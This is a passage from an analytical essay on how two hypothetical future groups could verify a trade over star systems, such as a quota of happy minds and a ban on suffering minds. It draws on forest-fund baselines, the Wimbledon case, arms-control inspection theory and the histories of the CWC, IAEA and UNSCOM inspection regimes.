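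The fund has not yet paid for any forest. The organisers now plan to start with $50 billion, of which $10 billion would come from governments and charities. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reported pledges totalling $7.8 billion at the COP31 climate summit on 11 November. Canada then offered up to 560 million Canadian dollars over four years, and Norway's climate minister put the total at about $8.4 billion, according to Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*. Norway's loan of up to $3 billion depends on the fund reaching $10 billion by the end of 2026. Even if it does, the first payments may not come until 2028, according to Mongabay's *Brazil’s forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025). WRI expected the full $125 billion to yield $3 billion to $4 billion a year for forests. At that rate, $50 billion might yield only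 $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

### When there is nobody to compare with

Researchers could judge Guyana's forest programme by comparing Guyana with other forested countries. If only two groups divide the stars, one valuing nature and the other welfare, the welfare group has no second nature group without a deal to use as a control. With hundreds of groups, it might find some with values similar to its partner's, but they might also be behaving badly in the hope of later selling a promise to stop.

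The groups could create a control inside the nature group's share. For a trial century, the quota could apply to 500 systems chosen at random, and the nature group could do as it liked in the other 500. But the nature group would know which systems were in each half, and could move the happy minds it would have created anyway into the first 500 to make the deal look effective. The welfare group would not accept such a trial for the ban, because it would have to allow suffering in the control systems.

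If AI systems make the nature group's decisions, a better control might be a copy of those systems from before the group expected to trade. The inspectors could present the copy with a simulated future in which nobody offered a deal and see what it chose, an experiment that forest researchers can't run. With each later century, though, its choices would be weaker evidence of what the group would have done without a deal.

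A baseline fixed before talks begin does not need a third party. Each group could seal its plans in a cryptographic commitment before it knew who its partner would be or what that partner wanted. A group that expected to trade would still have a reason to seal a worse plan than its real one. To discourage this, the groups could draw lots, so that one time in ten there was no deal and each group had to carry out its sealed plan. A nature group that wanted to spend 4% on happy minds but had sealed 0% would then risk having to create none. The lottery would not work for the ban, because the welfare group would be insisting that its partner create the suffering the partner had threatened.

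Norway used past behaviour as its baseline, which a seller cannot change once it is recorded. Newly divided shares have no such history. The groups might have earlier records from their home systems, but even accurate records can be a poor guide to what would have happened next, as Brazil's fall in clearing before 2008 shows.

Paying for the state of the resource would only partly work in a moral trade. The welfare group could pay a fixed amount for every clean system, without asking what the nature group had planned. But the forest fund offers the same price per hectare to more than 70 countries, so no single country can raise it much by threatening to cut down its trees. The welfare group is buying from only one seller, so the price is negotiated, and the nature group can ask for more if it appears more dangerous. To prevent this, the welfare group would have to set a price before the talks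 and refuse to raise it, whatever the nature group said it might do.

Short deals also need no comparison group. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest to achieve when a deal lasts about a year and the parties are friends or know each other's character. The two groups could renew the quota every century, using what they had learned about each other's values. They would have to accept some posturing before each renewal, and a term would be pointless if it ended before news could travel between them. Short terms work worst for the spared systems, because a century of protection is worth little to the nature group if the welfare group can dismantle the planets afterwards.

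The welfare group could also offer its 300 systems only for happy minds and for changes to the wildlife that the nature group clearly wants to keep, and accept the ban on deliberately created suffering as part of the deal without giving anything for it. If the nature group then threatened to run suffering minds unless it received more, carrying out the threat would use up its energy and gain it nothing it valued.

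## Monitoring and each group's sovereignty over its share

Most of the checks described so far require the nature group to let outsiders look into its share, through inspectors, taps on its cables or copies of its records. The group could object even if it meant to keep every promise.

One objection to monitoring is that it exposes secrets and weaknesses, such as the state of a system's defences. It can also give outsiders leverage over the group's internal choices. If the nature group needs a finding of compliance to get its deposit back, the welfare group could withhold that finding until the nature group supports it in an unrelated dispute. An arbiter that kept broadening the definition of "suffering" could end up deciding how the nature group raises its children.

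Another objection is that monitoring would intrude on residents who never agreed to the deal. Read literally, the ban on suffering minds covers a resident in mourning, so checking compliance would mean inspecting every mind in the share. The happy minds would be inspected most closely, and they could not have agreed to this because they did not exist when the groups signed.

An AI inspector that reports only a verdict limits what the welfare group can learn, but it still reads the residents' minds. It may therefore do nothing to address an objection to the mind-reading itself.

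### Whether a promise gives up sovereignty

The classic reply to the objection about outside control is that making binding promises is one of the things a sovereign can do. It comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921, the English steamship Wimbledon arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and refused to let the ship through. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations with which it was at peace. Germany argued that a neutral's right to stop such cargoes was an essential part of its sovereignty and could not be given up in advance.

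The court ruled against Germany. The judges wrote that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They accepted that a promise restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, and that courts should therefore read an unclear restriction narrowly. But they found the words about the canal clear. Under the same approach, the welfare group would be unwise to accept a clause that allowed only "reasonable inspection", because a narrow reading might let the nature group keep inspectors out of anything the deal did not name.

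The reply is good but limited. A nature group that could not bind itself could never have obtained the 300 wild systems, so the power to make promises adds to what it can achieve. The reply also suits a voluntary trade better than it suited Germany, which had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war. But it does not make inspections safer, because a group can freely agree to something that later helps an enemy attack it.

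It is less clear that a promise binds people born a thousand years later. The court treated Germany as one continuing party and cited the Suez and Panama canals as cases where states had accepted restrictions meant to be permanent. Such restrictions have not always lasted. Panama granted the United States control of the canal zone "in perpetuity" in 1903, but the two countries renegotiated in 1977, and Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999. Germany repudiated the rules for the Kiel Canal in 1936.

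If sovereignty includes the power to make promises, founders who commit their successors for a million years leave them with less of it. A defender of the founders could answer that the successors also inherit the benefits of the promise, just as someone who inherits a mortgaged house can't keep the house and ignore the mortgage. But an heir can refuse both. By this reasoning, later generations should be free to leave the deal if they give up its benefits. The nature group's descendants could abandon the quota and let the welfare group take back some of its 300 systems. The welfare group would find it much harder to accept an exit from the ban, since that would permit the suffering it had made the trade to prevent.

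Forethought describes some ways to let parties revisit a deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, concluded that they had misjudged it given what they could have known at the time. This would protect successors from a foolish bargain without letting them escape an unlucky one, but the model would have to be good at distinguishing the two.

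The judges in the Wimbledon case did not have to consider individual residents, who may object to a promise their government made. Governments that admit foreign inspectors deal with such objections in domestic law. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, IAEA inspectors and the officials with them must show identification to a location's owner or occupant before they enter, and the law also provides for warrants. These rules govern how inspectors enter, but they do not let an unwilling occupant cancel the treaty.

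Inspections for the quota could respect the wishes of the nature group's residents more fully than inspections for the ban. The group only has to show that it has enough happy minds to meet the quota, so inspectors could examine only minds that volunteered. Enforcing the ban would require searching other minds too, because anyone running a suffering mind would refuse on its behalf. The groups could offer residents who objected to that search at most the chance to leave, which would help little if they had nowhere else to live.

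### When thorough inspection makes a deal impossible

The objection about secrets can prevent a deal altogether. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money, because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to defeat the state that admits them. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, since a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory.

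In their model, one state might arm itself and the other might monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm. Each attempt has some chance of success, and the monitoring state has some chance of detecting it, which is higher if the other state has admitted monitors. Admitting monitors may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a fight.

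A deal with monitors has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Under the transparency requirement, monitors must be likely enough to detect secret arming that the monitored state gains nothing by trying it. Under the security requirement, the monitoring state must not do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The terms also have to leave the monitored state at least as well off as if it expelled the monitors and armed openly. If what each side could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than there is to divide, no terms can satisfy both sides.

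Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state with perfect monitoring would know at once that its rival had started to arm, so it could respond at least as well as it could have without a deal. Inspections are unnecessary if each side can already see enough from outside. In all other cases, a deal requires enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it is unsafe. Their online appendix extends the main results to a version of the model in which both states may arm.

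A simplified example with the two groups shows how the range of possible deals can disappear. Let *p* be the chance that inspections catch a breach. Suppose the nature group would gain 20 systems' worth of value from an undetected breach and lose 30 if caught. The group has no expected gain from cheating if *p* is at least 20/(20 + 30), or 40%.

Suppose also that the whole deal creates 40 systems' worth of value, and that the nature group could get 10 by expelling the inspectors and breaking its promises openly. The terms must leave it at least 10, so the welfare group can get at most 30. Now let *X* be what the welfare group could gain by attacking, after the cost of the fighting, if it had learned everything that perfect inspections would reveal. If the danger rises in proportion to *p*, the welfare group keeps the deal only when *pX* is 30 or less. A deal therefore needs

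40% ≤ *p* ≤ 30/*X*.

| What perfect inspections would let the welfare group gain (*X*) | Highest safe chance of detection | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 systems | 30% | None, because deterrence needs 40% |
| 75 systems | 40% | Only at exactly 40% |
| 50 systems | 60% | From 40% to 60% |
| 25 systems | 100% | Anything from 40% up |

A technique that catches the same breaches but reveals half as much of military use cuts *X* from 100 to 50, which is enough to make the deal possible. Limiting an AI inspector to one-word answers is valuable for this reason, as is comparing sealed objects, as in the warhead protocol. *X* would be small even without such techniques if, as MacAskill thinks, star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. The weakest part of the example is the assumption that danger rises smoothly, because one glimpse of an encryption key could do more harm than a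 thousand ordinary visits.

The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 followed this pattern. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, since they would let Soviet inspectors study its stealth technology. The negotiators settled on continuous monitoring of one missile factory on each side. The United States devised a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

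Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them under construction. Checking air and land forces would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to making warplanes. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. A nature group that looks stronger than it is would have the same reason to refuse inspections.

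Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, but a state could make the weapons quickly at any of its military bases, so checking the ban on weapons would expose many more secrets. The site promise resembles the ban on production, since dismantling a planet is slow and visible from far away. The ban on suffering minds resembles the ban on weapons, because a breach can be tiny and could happen inside the nature group's most sensitive installations.

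### What treaties let inspectors see

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge" inspection of any facility in another member's territory, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The rules appear in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

1. The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they reach its point of entry. The team may not include citizens of the accusing or the accused state.
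2. The state and the team negotiate the boundary of the site. Meanwhile, the state must record every vehicle that leaves, and the team watches the exits once it arrives.
3. The state must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
4. Inside, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit chemical tests to showing whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the team to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.
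5. If the state withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The last two steps are known as managed access. The state may use it to protect national security, but not to hide a breach.

The two groups could copy the duty to offer other evidence, but many of the other rules would not work for digital minds. A covered tank still holds its chemicals, but inspectors can't tell what a computer was running once it has been logged off. In 108 hours, the nature group could wipe every machine at the site. Inspectors may not search people on their way out, so somebody could also carry out a suffering mind on a small storage device. Any covered machine would need a sealed AI inspector already in place.

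The right to a challenge inspection has also gone unused. More than two decades after the convention took effect, Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". Andersson Sundén and co-authors observe that states do not make formal accusations when the suspect has a powerful protector. For AI treaties, they suggest inspections that start automatically when monitors detect something unusual. Automatic triggers would also prevent the welfare group from threatening an inspection to win concessions from the nature group on something else.

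Nuclear inspectors have gained wider access over time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that they had almost entirely missed on yearly visits to declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In response, the IAEA's members adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report its uranium mines, as well as related research that uses no nuclear material.

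The protocol limits how the agency may use this access. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* quotes the rule that the agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check the declarations, though it may visit selected locations to look for undeclared material. NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021) adds that the agency must arrange managed access when a state asks for it.

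Other rules keep inspectors from taking charge. Under the agency's older model agreement, reprinted in IAEA (2026), a state can reject any inspector the agency proposes and can send its own officials with the inspectors, provided those officials do not cause delays. Inspectors may not operate a facility or give orders to its staff. The trading groups could adopt this last rule, except where they had agreed that an inspector could cut the power to a suffering mind.

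The strongest states have obtained easier terms. NTI (2021) reports that the American version of the protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, and that the United States decides when and where managed access applies. The United States was already a recognised nuclear power, so inspections there were never meant to prove that it had no nuclear weapons. A similar exemption would defeat the ban on suffering minds, because the exempt systems would be the obvious place to break it.

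### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to help the IAEA dismantle its nuclear programme. Iraq obstructed many of the commission's inspections, and senior American officials concluded that it must be hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, suggest instead that Iraq obstructed the inspections because they threatened Saddam Hussein's hold on power. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

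The inspectors had good reason to visit the places that mattered most to Saddam's safety. His palaces, where he lived, were big enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that protected him also concealed the weapons programmes. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

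Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about inspections is more convincing than the claim about the war. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so proof that he had disarmed might not have saved him. The searches that settled whether Iraq had disarmed took place after the invasion, when there was no longer a regime to protect.

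The case shows that a refusal may be only weak evidence of a violation. Suppose the welfare group thinks there is a 5% chance that the nature group has broken the ban. Suppose also that a guilty group would refuse an inspection 90% of the time, and an honest one 60% of the time because inspections are dangerous. A refusal then raises the estimate only to about 7%. If inspections were so safe that an honest group would refuse just 5% of the time, a refusal would raise it to about 49%. Safer inspections therefore help the welfare group even when the nature group refuses them.

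UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but one government used it to gather intelligence. The two groups would have to protect a neutral inspectorate from infiltration by either of them. Limiting the information inspectors can send home would protect it better than restricting their nationality.

### Who inspects whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University that covers arms-control agreements since 1817. Several teams analysed it at a two-day research event in April 2026. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 95% of the arrangements in treaties between two states (58 of 61), but in 53% of those in treaties with more members. In these larger treaties, a body created by the treaty did the checking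 in another 26% of arrangements, and an existing outside body did it in the remaining 21%.

Independent bodies accounted for only about a fifth of all the arrangements but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections that the agreements provided for. They also tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other examined particular items in more depth. According to Andersson Sundén and his co-authors, independent bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. But all ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation were in two-party treaties.

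Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their checks. The score gave the most weight to the number of checks and how deep inspectors could go. START I and New START, two treaties between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 59 and 57, followed by the INF Treaty at 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the high scores better than the danger of the weapons does, since each superpower could demand from the other the same access it gave.

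The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and a low score does not always mean poor access. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, yet it lets its leading members inspect any station on the continent at any time. They can allow this because they keep few secrets there.

These results suggest that two equally strong groups would probably inspect each other and could agree on deep access. But the running example is less symmetrical than the superpower treaties. The nature group would send inspectors to 300 idle systems, while the welfare group would want to search everywhere the nature group lives. The nature group therefore has more to lose from inspections and less chance to demand the same access in return, which makes an independent inspectorate more attractive to it.

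### Deals that need less access

The groups could avoid some of these conflicts by choosing a deal that is easier to check. Forethought suggests that early agreements about future resources could cover only who owns them, and not how they are used. The welfare group and the nature group could swap star systems and then do as they liked with what they owned. They would only have to inspect each system before the swap and watch their borders afterward.

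A swap benefits both groups only if they value different systems. If all the systems are alike, every system one group gains is a loss to the other. But suppose 300 of the welfare group's systems have beautiful planets and dim stars, each with 5% of the Sun's output, for a total of 15 Suns. The nature group could offer in exchange 20 stars like the Sun that have no planets it cares about. This swap, which requires no inspection of minds, would give the welfare group the energy of five more Suns and the nature group 280 more systems.

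Under the swap, the welfare group loses the ban, which it valued more than anything else in the original deal. The swap also rules out what Forethought calls hybrid goods, in which the same resources serve two sets of values. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a star system could keep its planets wild and still power an enormous number of happy minds. If each system belongs entirely to one group, neither group has a reason to arrange this.

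For the quota, the groups could put all the promised happy minds in 100 systems they run jointly. The welfare group's staff would see the minds every day, and the nature group could keep its secrets elsewhere. But the nature group could no longer power happy minds with spare energy from its own cities, and a quarrel between the managers could stop the work. The quota would also become a fixed amount of energy, so the welfare group would lose its claim to any growth.

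Joint sites could also make the ban easier to check if the nature group accepted a wider one. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell military vehicles from civilian ones by banning all motor vehicles. The nature group could promise to keep every machine out of 850 wild systems and to confine its own society to the remaining 50. Inspectors could search the wild systems freely, because there would be no secrets in them and any machine would be a breach. Only the 50 inhabited systems would need managed access. The nature group could never use the other 850 for industry, which it may not mind. Inspectors could still overlook a small computer, and they would have to decide separately what to do about suffering animals.

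Exchanging in stages limits how much either group can lose before it finds out that the other has cheated. The nature group could create one system's worth of happy minds, the welfare group could hand over three wild systems in return, and they could repeat this 100 times. If cheating at one stage gained a hundredth as much as before, or 0.2 systems' worth, and getting caught still lost the cheater 30, a 0.7% chance of detection at each stage would be enough to deter it. A partner that cheated at every stage would still have nearly an even chance of getting caught eventually. The total amount of inspection therefore does not fall, but inspectors learn less on each visit, and the secrets they learn early may be out of date by the later stages.

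If the transfer happened in stages, groups 1,000 light years apart would need at least 200,000 years for 100 rounds, and wild systems would have no protection until they were transferred. Forethought warns that if the groups also renegotiated the terms at each stage, they might race to build up their strength beforehand, and the stronger one would get most of the benefit.

Larger deposits, held in escrow by a third party until the deal is complete, can substitute for some of the access. If the nature group stood to lose the equivalent of 180 systems when caught, instead of 30, a 10% chance of detection would be enough. Inspections at that level would let the welfare group gain only 10 systems by attacking, even in the worst case in the table. That is less than the 30 it can get from the deal, so the deal would be possible without any better technique.

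Forethought points out that escrow can hold only what the parties already own, but the groups do own their stars. The nature group could deposit wild systems and lose almost nothing, since it wants nobody to use them anyway. If the welfare group deposited systems, it would lose all the happy lives it could have created there in the meantime. If a group forfeits its deposit, the systems should not go to the accuser, because the welfare group could then gain more from a false accusation than from an honest deal.

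The holder of the deposits would have to be strong enough to stop either group from accessing them, which would make it a danger to both. Forethought notes that the temptation to capture such an enforcer has always been too strong, though it thinks a force controlled by jointly designed AI systems might be much harder to capture.
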